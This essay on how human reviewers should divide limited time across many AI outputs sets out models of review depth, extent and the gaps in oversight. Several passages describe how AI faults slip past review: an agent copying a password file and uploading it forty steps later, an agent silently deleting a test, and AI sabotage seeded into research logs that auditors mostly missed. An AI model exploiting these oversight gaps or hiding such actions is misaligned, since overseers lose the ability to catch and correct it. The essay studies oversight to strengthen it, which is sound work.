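# How many AI outputs to review, and how closely: human oversight under limited attention

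## Reviewing AI outputs: what extent and depth mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. Much of this work is review, in which a person looks at an answer, a code change, a medical report or the log of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) and decides whether it is acceptable. AI systems can produce far more than reviewers have time to check, so anyone who organises review has to decide how many outputs a person will look at (the extent of review) and how closely (its depth).

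*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people assigned and trained by an organisation monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or milder. One of the paper's examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist may correct the tool's report on a single patient, a developer may study its performance over many patients and retrain it, and a senior radiologist may audit past diagnoses. Extent and depth matter whenever someone reviews individual outputs, so they apply to the audit as much as to the first reading.

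### Approval, inspection and rating

A person can review an output before it has any effect. For example, an agent might prepare a payment and wait until someone clicks "approve". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, since nothing happens without them. It compares someone who watches a system that runs by default, and who can stop or change what it does, to a switch. The two may look much alike on a screen, but a system that acts only if someone approves has a gate, while one that acts unless someone objects within thirty seconds has a switch. The difference greatly affects the workload. Someone has to decide on every output that goes through a gate, and a backlog of reviews holds up the work, whereas a system with a switch carries on whether or not anyone is looking.

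Inspection afterwards means reading yesterday's logs or auditing a week's decisions. It is too late to change those decisions, so the inspector can only change how the system behaves from then on, by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. If an office holds a day's decisions until an evening check, Baum and Laux still class that as real-time oversight, because the reviewer can intervene before anything takes effect.

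People also review outputs to train a system. Baum and Laux mention annotators who repeatedly label examples that a learning system selects because it is most uncertain about them. Their labels become training data, and no output is held for their approval. An annotator who overlooks a fault in effect labels a faulty answer as good.

### More outputs than hours

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) attributes the shortage of reviewer time to a widening gap between two costs. The cost of having a machine do a task falls steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which do not grow in the same way. As the gap widens, agents can cheaply do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and verification becomes the scarce input. On this view, early AI products clustered around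 chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge those in seconds. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to deploy unchecked work, since a firm keeps the gains while others share the risk.

That model is theoretical, and the direction of the effect is open to dispute. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list ways that automating AI research could make oversight harder or easier. Automated researchers produce more experiments and code that need review, but they also leave extensive logs and may free human researchers to spend more time on oversight. Chan and colleagues say that most of the data needed to settle the question are missing.

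Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces the shortage to arithmetic. The setting is institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit AI-written material. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything is possible only if

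V × L ≤ C.

When the load V × L exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(VL) falls below one. Reviewers then skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly.

In an invented example, a team has ten reviewer-hours a day. Each output needs a twelve-minute review. One output in ten contains a fault, and a review finds the fault in four out of five faulty outputs. When the team cannot review every output, it picks outputs at random and still spends twelve minutes on each.

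| Outputs per day | Hours needed | Coverage ratio | Faults present | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.25 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The team finds an average of four faults a day in every row. A manager who reads only the log of found faults would not notice the number of missed faults rising from one to sixteen. Similarly, Naito argues more generally that missed errors grow with volume, while an institution's feedback responds only to the errors it has seen.

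With a hundred outputs a day, the team could instead review all of them for six minutes each. This would catch more faults overall only if a six-minute review found more than 40% of the faults in an output. If reviewers spend most of the six minutes working out what the output is about, they will find far fewer than half the faults they would find in twice the time.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it simplifies by using a single L for every output. A patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification takes far less work to examine than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Counting applications would miss this difference, so Naito measures load in time.

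*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that if load grows at a compound rate while hiring adds capacity only linearly, load will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start. If load grows 30% a year and capacity does not otherwise increase, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. If capacity compounds at least as fast as load, load never overtakes it. Naito restricts the argument to fields with open submission, where the volume of submissions is not tied to what reviewers can check. The argument does not cover a hospital that applies an AI tool to its own patients. Presumably it also does not cover a company that reviews the work of its own agents, since the company can run fewer of them.

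### The terms

An *output* is one unit of AI work that someone submits for review, such as an answer, a code change, an action, or an agent's whole run. A *fault* is anything in an output that the reviewer ought to catch. What counts as a fault depends on the reviewer's assignment. For example, clumsy variable names are not faults in a security review.

*Extent*, written e, is the share of outputs that a person reviews; "breadth" means the same. *Depth*, written d, is the probability that a review finds a fault that is there. To find a fault is to identify it, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected every output unread would have perfect depth. The *catch rate* is the share of all faults that reviewers find. If they choose outputs at random and work without software support, the catch rate is e × d. In the middle row of the table that makes 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. (Naito also uses the letter d,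 but for the probability that anyone detects an error at all, which is nearer to the catch rate.)

The *attention budget*, T, is the total reviewer time available in a period, which in practice is Naito's C. If each review takes t minutes, the reviewers can manage any combination for which e × V × t is at most T. For the team with 600 minutes and a hundred outputs, e × t can be at most six minutes. They can spend six minutes on every output, twelve on half of them, or an hour on a tenth of them.

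A reviewer spends part of t working out what an output is about before checking any of it. This time is the *orientation cost*, c, and a review shorter than c has a depth of roughly zero. Naito describes a similar step, called triage. Someone who reads AI-written text must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference or states an opinion, because each calls for a different test, whereas someone who reads a thermometer already knows that the reading is a temperature. Orientation cost includes more than triage, since the reviewer of a code change, for example, also has to learn what the program does.

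Naito also includes judgment and response in per-item load. Judgment is the checking itself. Response is what the institution does next, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a patch. Response may draw on the same pool of hours, but it adds nothing to depth. Naito expects more accurate AI to leave the load from triage and response unchanged and to reduce the load from judgment, largely for the bad reason that reviewers check less when errors are rare.

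### Hard cases

An output is whatever the reviewer's verdict applies to. An agent that repairs a bug may take 200 steps, such as opening files, running tests, editing code, installing a package and writing a summary. If a person approves each step before the agent takes it, there are 200 outputs, but if the person accepts or rejects the finished run as a whole, there is one. Baum and Laux meet the same difficulty in classifying the role of a driver whose self-driving car needs confirmation for every lane change but picks its route alone. Whether the driver is a gate or a switch depends on whether one means the lane changes or the route.

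The choice of unit changes the figures. Suppose ten such runs arrive in a day and the reviewer reads twenty randomly chosen steps from each. Extent is 100% by runs and 10% by steps. If every fault is visible within a single step, both counts give the same catch rate, because the higher extent in the count by runs is offset by its shallower depth. But some faults only show across several steps. For example, an agent might copy a file of passwords to a temporary folder for a sensible reason, then upload the folder forty steps later for another sensible reason. A person who judged the steps one at a time could review all 200 and approve every one. The run is the only workable unit for faults of this kind, so an extent figure means very little without its unit.

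If the reviewer reads only the start of the run and the summary at the end, then with the run as the unit, the run counts as reviewed, but at low depth. The depth also varies widely between faults. It might be 0.9 for a mistake in the summary and zero for a test that the agent deleted at step 90 and never mentioned again. Any single figure for depth is an average over the faults that occur, so it would drop if agents began to make mistakes in the middle of runs more often, even if the reviewer's habits stayed the same.

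If extent is counted by steps, the same behaviour has low extent, and the formula e × d no longer applies because the first and last steps are not a random sample. Suppose the reviewer reads a tenth of the steps, those steps contain half of all faults, and the depth of review for them is 0.8. The reviewer would catch 40% of all faults, whereas the formula would give 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%.

If someone without medical training spends five minutes reviewing a drug recommendation, the review counts in full towards extent and uses five minutes of the budget, but its depth for a wrong dose is about zero. Another hour would not help much. Depth may be good for other faults, since the same person would notice that the text names the wrong patient. Gaube and colleagues argue, on conceptual grounds and without measuring it, that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's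 ability to identify them and on whether the available interventions work. Depth covers the first two conditions. It depends on the reviewer, the type of output and the time spent, so a quoted depth of 0.8 should be accompanied by who did the reviews and what they reviewed. Depth does not cover the third condition, because a reviewer who spots a fault but has no power to stop it still raises the catch rate, even though the harm goes ahead.

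### Figures that stand in for depth

Depth is hard to observe, because a reviewer's records do not include the faults that the reviewer missed. Organisations can easily record how long reviews take, how many comments reviewers leave and how often they approve outputs, but may mistake these measures for depth.

Time spent on a review includes getting oriented and writing a response, and the remaining time may be worth little if the reviewer lacks the training to judge the output, as when an untrained person reads a drug recommendation. The number of comments is also an unreliable measure, because a reviewer can write twenty comments about naming and overlook a security hole, or write none because the output was fine. The approval rate depends on both the quality of the review and the quality of the work. If reviewers never reject a sound output, a 95% approval rate is equally consistent with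 a system that errs 5% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or a system that errs 25% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in five.

Chan and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight (expertise, staff, tools) from the oversight it achieves, since a company may have enough staff time but not use it, to save money or out of negligence. Both differ from the amount of oversight the work demands. The metrics they propose include the time researchers spend on oversight, which tracking software can record, and the proportion of AI-produced work that has defects, broken down by the level of oversight it received. Defect rates are a more direct measure of whether oversight works, but people presumably review the riskiest work most closely, so a naive comparison could make careful review look harmful.

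The measure closest to depth comes from an experiment in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work inside a closed copy of the company's research environment, then count how many attempts the company's oversight catches. Each attempt is a *seeded fault*, a known fault placed among the outputs to see how often reviewers find it. The result describes the company's whole oversight system, including any monitoring software, so it is closer to a catch rate than to the depth of one person's review. Chan and colleagues add that the closed environment may not fully reflect the real one. They consider time tracking among the easiest oversight metrics to start with and the defect figures the most laborious, so the first numbers that companies collect will probably be the less informative ones.

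### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no general minimum for how many outputs of a high-risk system people must review, or how closely. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. *Article 14* requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), override the system's output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

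For remote biometric identification, the article does set the extent of review. The organisation using the system may not act on any match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight does not require a person in every decision. On their account, an overseer stands outside the chain that leads to a decision and is prepared and able to intervene. Someone who must approve every output may click "approve" without any judgment. Extent is then 1 but depth is near zero, and the system has a human gate without oversight. The argument fits the general part of Article 14 well, although Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms. The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches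 is a gate by their definitions. Their argument is not a reason to review only a token sample, because their overseer must be able to reduce risk substantially. That is hard for someone who sees one output in a thousand when a single bad output can do serious harm.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

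As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The underlying obligations have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

### Two meanings of complementarity

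*Extent-depth complementarity* is the property that reviewing more outputs raises the value of reviewing each one closely, and the reverse. It follows from the product e × d and concerns two uses of the same reviewer hours. *Human-AI complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, because the person has to override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. (Baum and Laux have yet another use for the word: they call a person and a machine complementary when each reaches a judgment separately.)

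One of these properties can hold without the other. If radiologists overrule a scanning tool wrongly as often as rightly, they add nothing to its accuracy, so there is no synergy. But if they pick scans at random, the share of the tool's faults they find is still the share of scans they read times the depth of their reading.

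## How to split limited review time between many outputs and few

If reviewers pick outputs at random from a batch that contains F faults, the number of faults they can expect to catch is

faults caught = F × e × d(t).

Here e is the extent of review and d(t) is the depth reached in t minutes of checking. From here on, t excludes the orientation time c, so one review takes t + c minutes.

### Complements that compete for the same hours

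Suppose there are 20 faults, and reviewers look at a tenth of the outputs with a depth of 0.4. They catch 0.8 faults on average. If they doubled the extent to a fifth of the outputs, they would catch another 0.8, or another 1.6 if the depth were 0.8 throughout. Similarly, raising the depth from 0.4 to 0.8 lets them catch another 0.8 faults when they see a tenth of the outputs and another 1.6 when they see a fifth.

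In general, the number of faults caught rises with extent at the rate F × d(t). Another minute of checking raises that rate by F × d′(t), where d′(t) is the gain in depth from that minute. This is the cross-derivative of faults caught with respect to extent and time. It is positive as long as more checking raises the chance of finding a fault, which makes extent and time what economists call complements.

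The result depends almost entirely on the formula being right to multiply extent by depth. The formula assumes that outputs are selected at random and that depth stays the same as extent grows, which human reviewers may not manage. Extent and depth are complements in terms of the number of faults caught, but they do not interact in percentage terms, because doubling the extent doubles the number caught at any depth.

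The attention budget sets extent and depth against each other. If reviewers examine n outputs, their time has to satisfy

n × (t + c) = T,

so a minute spent on one output is lost to the others. This does not contradict the complementarity, which describes what happens when one quantity rises and the other stays where it was. That takes extra hours. The budget limits which combinations the reviewers can afford. A farmer who fences a rectangular field is in the same position: an extra metre of length adds more area to a wide field than to a narrow one, but with a fixed amount of fence a longer field has to be narrower.

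The best split between many outputs and few depends on how quickly a review gains depth with time and on how long the reviewer needs to get oriented in each output. It can be an extreme, with the time spent on very few outputs or spread across as many as possible.

### A thousand outputs and ten hours

Take 1,000 outputs with 20 faults among them, a budget of 600 minutes, and the detection curve

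d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/5).

On this curve, a reviewer who has not yet found the fault has the same chance of finding it in the next minute, however long they have already looked. Finding it takes five minutes on average. Depth is 18% after one minute, 63% after five and 86% after ten, so each minute adds less than the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes the same curve from search theory, where it describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the target is.

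The curve is an assumption. There is evidence that depth rises with time, but it doesn't establish the curve's shape. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect. Naito notes that patent examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that the average validity of those patents is lower.

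Since n = T/(t + c), the expected catch is

(F × T/N) × d(t)/(t + c),

where N is the number of outputs. With these figures the first factor is 12. The table shows the result for an orientation cost of zero and of one minute.

| Checking time per output | Outputs reviewed (c = 0) | Faults caught (c = 0) | Outputs reviewed (c = 1) | Faults caught (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 1,000 | 2.26 | 375 | 0.85 |
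| 1 minute | 600 | 2.18 | 300 | 1.09 |
| 2 minutes | 300 | 1.98 | 200 | 1.32 |
| 2.86 minutes | 210 | 1.83 | 155 | 1.35 |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 1.52 | 100 | 1.26 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 1.04 | 55 | 0.94 |

If reviewers need no time to orient themselves to a new output, they should give every output 36 seconds, because the first minute on a new output is always more valuable than the second minute on an old one. Extent and depth are complements in this case too, but the best plan is still to review as many outputs as possible.

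The best plan changes a good deal if reviewers need one minute to get oriented on each output. Ten hours is then too short even to get oriented on all 1,000. Reviewers who check each output for 36 seconds get through 375 outputs, but orientation takes up 375 of their 600 minutes. Those who check each output for ten minutes lose little time to orientation, but they spend much of the day on later minutes of checking that reveal very little. The best plan is to check about 155 outputs for about 2.9 minutes each. Checking for anywhere from two to five minutes catches at least 93% as many faults as the best plan, so a team does not need to know its detection curve precisely. Even the best plan misses more than 18 of the 20 faults, and only more hours or faster checking could change that.

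The size of c will vary with the work. Formal software inspections also take a fixed amount of time to set up, however long the inspection itself lasts. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives typical figures of two staff-hours for planning and half an hour for the kick-off. That time goes into organising people more than into understanding code. The Chromium OS comparison is more relevant to orientation, because reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability if they had reviewed the same file before and less likely if the change touched many directories, while general reviewing experience did not help. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that much of a review goes into learning what the code does.

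### When to stop and take the next output

The best checking time is the one that makes d(t)/(t + c) as large as possible. Setting the derivative of that ratio to zero gives

d′(t) = d(t)/(t + c).

The left side is what the next minute on the present output would add to depth. The right side is the average depth gained per minute over the whole review, with orientation included. A reviewer should carry on while the next minute is better than that average and stop when it drops to the average. At 2.86 minutes in the example, both sides are 11.3 percentage points per minute. After five minutes another minute on the same output would add only about 7 points, so the reviewer would do better to start on a new one. (Ecologists use the same condition, under the name of the marginal value theorem, to predict when a foraging animal should leave one patch of food for the next.)

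If outputs become harder to understand, reviewers should look at fewer of them for longer. When orientation takes four minutes per output, the best plan is to check 65 outputs for 5.2 minutes each, and the expected catch falls to 0.84.

The rule does not depend on the number of faults or the size of the budget. If faults were twice as common, the team would catch twice as many with the same split. If it had twenty hours instead of ten, it should still check each output for 2.86 minutes, but review 310 outputs instead of 155. It should check outputs more closely only once it has more than 3,860 minutes, which is enough to cover all 1,000 at that depth. With 3,860 minutes it would catch 8.7 of the 20 faults. With 10,000 minutes it could check every output for nine minutes and catch 16.7.

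When outputs are similar and selected at random, a larger budget should go to reviewing more outputs at the same depth, even though extent and depth are complements. This is because the stopping rule fixes the depth until there are no unread outputs left.

### Faults that take long study

On the curve above, the first minute of checking is the most productive. Some faults only become visible once a reviewer has put several things together, like the agent that copies a file of passwords and uploads the folder forty steps later. Suppose the reviewer has to find two clues in turn, and each takes five minutes on average. The detection curve is then

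d(t) = 1 − (1 + t/5) × exp(−t/5).

This S-shaped curve is almost flat at first, rises most steeply at five minutes and then levels off. One minute of checking gives a depth of under 2%.

Now a few deep reviews catch more faults than many shallow ones, even if orientation takes no time. Spending 36 seconds on each of the 1,000 outputs catches 0.13 faults on average, while spending nine minutes on each of 67 outputs catches 0.72. If orientation takes one minute per output, the best plan is to review 54 outputs for ten minutes each, which catches 0.65 faults. The plan that was best for simple faults, 2.86 minutes on each of 155 outputs, would catch only 0.35.

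A real batch contains both kinds of fault. If half the faults need one clue and half need two, the best single plan is to spend about five minutes on each of 100 outputs, which catches 0.63 of the simple faults and 0.26 of the others. A team that tunes its checking time to the faults in its log will probably settle on shorter reviews, because the log contains mostly simple faults. A second reader can also make a review more thorough. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors had 90 minutes each to look for sabotage in the logs of research projects. Single audits scored 21.9% on average for identifying what the saboteur had done, with half credit for partial answers, and the best answers from two audits together scored 33.9%. The second audit doubles the hours, and the higher score assumes that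 someone can tell which of the auditors' answers are right.

Scalable oversight is the search for techniques that let people judge an AI system's actions even when the system is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris focuses on systems that take a great many actions. People could understand any one of these actions given enough time, but they cannot spend that long on each. Shlegeris considers this case more central than the one people usually picture, in which actions are too subtle for any human ever to understand. With so many actions to review, an organisation has to decide how much labour to spend on each, which determines how subtle an action can be before reviewers fail to judge it. Some actions might be too subtle even for a project's entire budget. Shlegeris thinks this is unlikely for early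 systems that are not much smarter than people, but finds it very plausible that their dangerous actions would be too subtle for the budget each one actually gets.

Suppose finding a fault takes an hour on average instead of five minutes. A 2.86-minute check would then find it about one time in twenty. For an even chance, a reviewer would need 42 minutes, and the team could do only 14 such reviews in its ten hours. If all 20 faults were like this, the team would catch at most 0.17 a day, or one every six days, however it split its 600 minutes. For faults this subtle, the choice between many outputs and few hardly matters. The team would have to reduce the effort that checking takes, which Shlegeris considers the main purpose of scalable oversight techniques.

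Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of judgments a budget allows, from latency, the delay before each judgment arrives. The formulas above account only for throughput. If agents have to wait for approval, a plan with long reviews can satisfy the stopping rule and still delay the work. Shlegeris would like to see research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for instance in auditing code for backdoors. Such research would measure d(t), which has to be assumed in the calculations here.

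### Outputs with unequal stakes

So far, every fault has counted as equally harmful. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 outputs are payments. Payments are as likely to be faulty as other outputs, but a faulty payment does ten units of harm, compared with one for any other faulty output. The simple detection curve and the one-minute orientation time apply again.

A team that ignores the difference reviews 155 outputs at random, about 16 of them payments, and averts 2.6 units of harm on average. If it spends all ten hours on the payments instead, it can check each one for five minutes. Extent falls from 15.5% to 10%, and depth rises from 0.44 to 0.63. The team then averts 12.6 units of harm but catches 1.26 faults instead of 1.35, so a manager who judged review by the number of faults caught would conclude that it had got slightly worse.

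When stakes differ, the team should divide its time so that the last minute spent on each output it reviews averts the same expected harm. On this detection curve, an output with ten times the stakes justifies 5 × ln 10, or 11.5, extra minutes of checking. The team should therefore check each payment for about 14.4 minutes before opening any ordinary output. Doing that for all the payments would take 1,540 minutes including orientation, far more than the team has. A higher fault rate justifies extra time in the same way as higher stakes, because expected harm is the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do.

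All this depends on the team knowing which outputs are payments before anyone reads them. If it has to open an output to find out, it has already spent most of the time needed to get oriented. And a team that never opens ordinary outputs will not notice if they start to go wrong more often.

### When checking has a price instead of a budget

Lijo approaches the problem from the side of a single worker who receives one AI-written draft and decides how long to check it. No budget limits the worker, who simply tries to minimise expected minutes, including the minutes that someone else will lose if an error gets through. Let q be the probability that the draft contains an error and κ the average time needed to find it. Repairing an error that the worker finds costs R minutes, and an error that the worker misses costs M minutes later on. The best checking time is then

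κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(M − R),

and zero if q is below q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and M = 600, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. A worker should not check drafts that are wrong less often than this.

Checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate. As long as checking is still worthwhile at the lower rate, a tenfold drop in errors saves the same 11.5 minutes whether accuracy goes from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. (This matches the figure for the payments because both calculations use the same detection curve.) It also follows that while the error rate is above the threshold, a worker with correct beliefs lets errors through at the constant rate q†. A more accurate system therefore speeds up the work without lowering the rate of errors that get through, until it is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

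The stakes affect the result through M. In the team's batch, where 2% of outputs have a fault, Lijo's worker would check each output for 4.3 minutes. Checking 1,000 outputs would take about 4,300 minutes, seven times the team's budget, even though the model includes no time for orientation. If faults became rarer in every output alike, Lijo's worker would check less and do something else with the time, but the team has a fixed number of hours for review, and its best split would not change.

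The logarithmic relationship depends on the detection curve, and it no longer held when Lijo tried two other curves, one of them S-shaped. For any detection curve, however, the best checking time never falls when the worker believes errors are more common. Lijo derives this from Topkis's theorem, a standard result about complements, which here are believed error rate and checking time instead of extent and depth.

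Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and states that the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller AI model, wrote the drafts, each a brief with nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and checking a whole draft took nine lookups. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

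In one experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another, the reviewer knew the true error rate and chose how much to check. Its average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in about three in four reviews, at 5% it checked every line in just over half, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them. The average rose because the reviewer checked a larger share of the drafts completely, so in effect it adjusted how many drafts it checked rather than how closely it checked each one.

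This made little difference. After the first lookup, each further one added only 8 or 9 percentage points on average, with no sign of the gains shrinking, so stopping halfway had little advantage. Lijo estimated that a single lookup would have beaten both extremes by less than a minute per draft at an error rate of 2% and by about four minutes at 5%. Those estimates are based on 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups.

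Mistaken beliefs about the error rate did more damage. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the correct rate. All the missed errors were in lines that the reviewer never opened. Lijo tested one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, so the all-or-nothing pattern may reflect how that model follows arithmetic more than how checking works in general.

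Theory about human workers also predicts abrupt changes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a rational worker who chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. For a given amount of verification, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share handed over, so the best share is either nothing or everything. A tiny difference in checking skill can therefore lead one worker to do the task alone and another to delegate it. The amount of verification can still be intermediate, unlike in most of Lijo's reviews. They do not test the switch experimentally.

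### The breadth-depth dilemma

Decision researchers have studied a similar-looking problem, in which someone must decide how to divide a limited number of looks among many options before seeing any results. In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) give each option an unknown probability of success. Each look shows one success or failure, and after the last look the person picks the option that seems best. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a person with up to five looks should use each on a different option. With many more looks, the number of options to examine grows only with the square root of the number of looks. A person with 100 looks should examine ten options ten times each and ignore the rest.

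When good options are rare, it is better to look at more of the options, and one look per option remains best up to about ten looks in total. If results arrive in stages, the best plan is to look once at many options and then return to the most promising ones. The fixed square-root plan does less than 9% worse than this staged plan.

Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*, let the person divide time as finely as they like. When time is very short relative to the noise in the evidence, the best plan is to examine exactly five options for equal times, whatever the distribution of their values. The number comes from two opposing effects. The best of several options is likely to be better the more options there are, but spreading the time over M options weakens the evidence about each by a factor of the square root of M.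 For four, five and six options, the resulting scores are 0.515, 0.520 and 0.517, so five wins very narrowly. (In planning problems, where each choice leads to further choices, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, find that it is usually best to consider only two actions at each step and look many steps ahead.)

People come fairly close to these plans. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) gave 126 participants between 2 and 32 coins per round to buy sample apricots from imaginary suppliers before placing a large order with one of them. With two or three coins, participants tried nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With more coins, they concentrated on fewer suppliers than they could have tried, and the number they tried grew with roughly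 the three-quarter power of the budget.

Participants adapted too little to how common good suppliers were, trying too few suppliers when good ones were rare and too many when they were common. Because of this and their habit of spreading coins too evenly, they lost about 9% of the attainable result where good suppliers were rare and about 2.5% elsewhere. Their earlier experience also carried over, so they kept sampling too broadly after a block in which good suppliers were rare.

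In a follow-up, *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (Vidal, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), 40 people spread one budget over 10 or 20 successive purchases, so they could skip sampling before some purchases to save coins for others. Their spending varied more from purchase to purchase than was optimal, which modestly reduced their reward.

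The numbers from this research do not carry over to the review of AI outputs. A buyer needs only one good supplier, so ignoring 90 of 100 options does little harm if the remaining ten probably include a good one. But a team that ignores 90 of 100 outputs misses about 90% of the faults. For the same reason, five is not a special number of outputs to review when time is short. If reviewers need no time to orient themselves in each new output, and the simple detection curve holds, reviewing more outputs less closely always catches more faults. The apricot buyers had no equivalent of orientation time, since a coin bought the same information from a new supplier as from one they had already tried.

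For similar outputs, the best way for reviewers to split their time does not depend on how rare faults are. The advice to look broadly when good options are rare is therefore also misleading here, even though faults are usually rare. That advice suits a buyer, who wants to find at least one good option, but reviewers want to find as many faults as they can.

The models do fit a reviewer picking the best of several AI-written drafts. The 2022 experiment also suggests that people can learn to divide their attention sensibly, since participants moved closer to the best plan within a block when good suppliers were either rare or common. But they saw the result of each order immediately, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs may never learn of faults in the outputs they approved or did not open.

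## Finding faults, estimating how common they are, and giving feedback for training

The plans so far are all meant to catch as many faults, or prevent as much harm, as the available hours allow. People also review outputs to learn how often a system goes wrong, to compare two systems, or to produce ratings for training. The best balance between reviewing more outputs and reviewing each more closely depends on the purpose of the review.

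### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a team reviews n randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong. Faults could still be fairly common. Assume for now that a review never misses a fault. If a share p of all outputs is faulty, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

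p ≈ 3/n.

After 155 reviews found no faults, the team could use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.9% of outputs are faulty. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no faults.

Real reviews do miss faults. A review of depth d finds a fault with probability p × d, so p × d takes the place of p in the derivation and the bound becomes

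p ≈ 3/(n × d).

In the ten-hour example, the best plan was to review 155 outputs at a depth of 0.44. If those reviews find no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is still about 4.4%, or 44 faults in the batch of 1,000. The batch actually contains 20 faults, and the team would find none of them about one day in four.

The expected number of faults caught is p × n × d, and the bound also depends on n × d, so the plan that catches the most faults also gives the tightest bound. A team benefits from catching faults even if it doesn't know d, but it needs d to calculate the bound. If it wrongly believes that d is 0.9, it will report a bound of 2.2% when the evidence supports only 4.4%.

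This is a reason to review fewer outputs more closely when the aim is an estimate. Suppose the team assumes that a fault takes five minutes to find on average, but it really takes ten. If the team spends 2.86 minutes on each output, it would report a bound of 4.4% when the correct bound is 7.8%. If it spends ten minutes on each of 55 outputs, it would report 6.3% when the correct bound is 8.6%. The longer reviews give a looser bound, but the reported bound is closer to the correct one.

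When estimating how common faults are, the share of outputs reviewed matters much less than the number reviewed. If the team draws its 155 outputs from a million instead of a thousand, it catches almost none of the faults, but the bound on the fault rate is still 4.4%. Random selection matters more, since a sample of only payments gives no bound for ordinary outputs.

### Measuring depth

Seeded faults are one way to measure depth. If reviewers find 11 out of 25, the estimated depth is 0.44, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.63. Over that range, the bound from 155 clean reviews falls from about 7% to 3%. Seeded faults also take up review time, and they measure depth accurately only if they are as hard to find as real ones. A wrong digit in a table is much easier to plant than a convincing fault that shows only across several steps of an agent's run.

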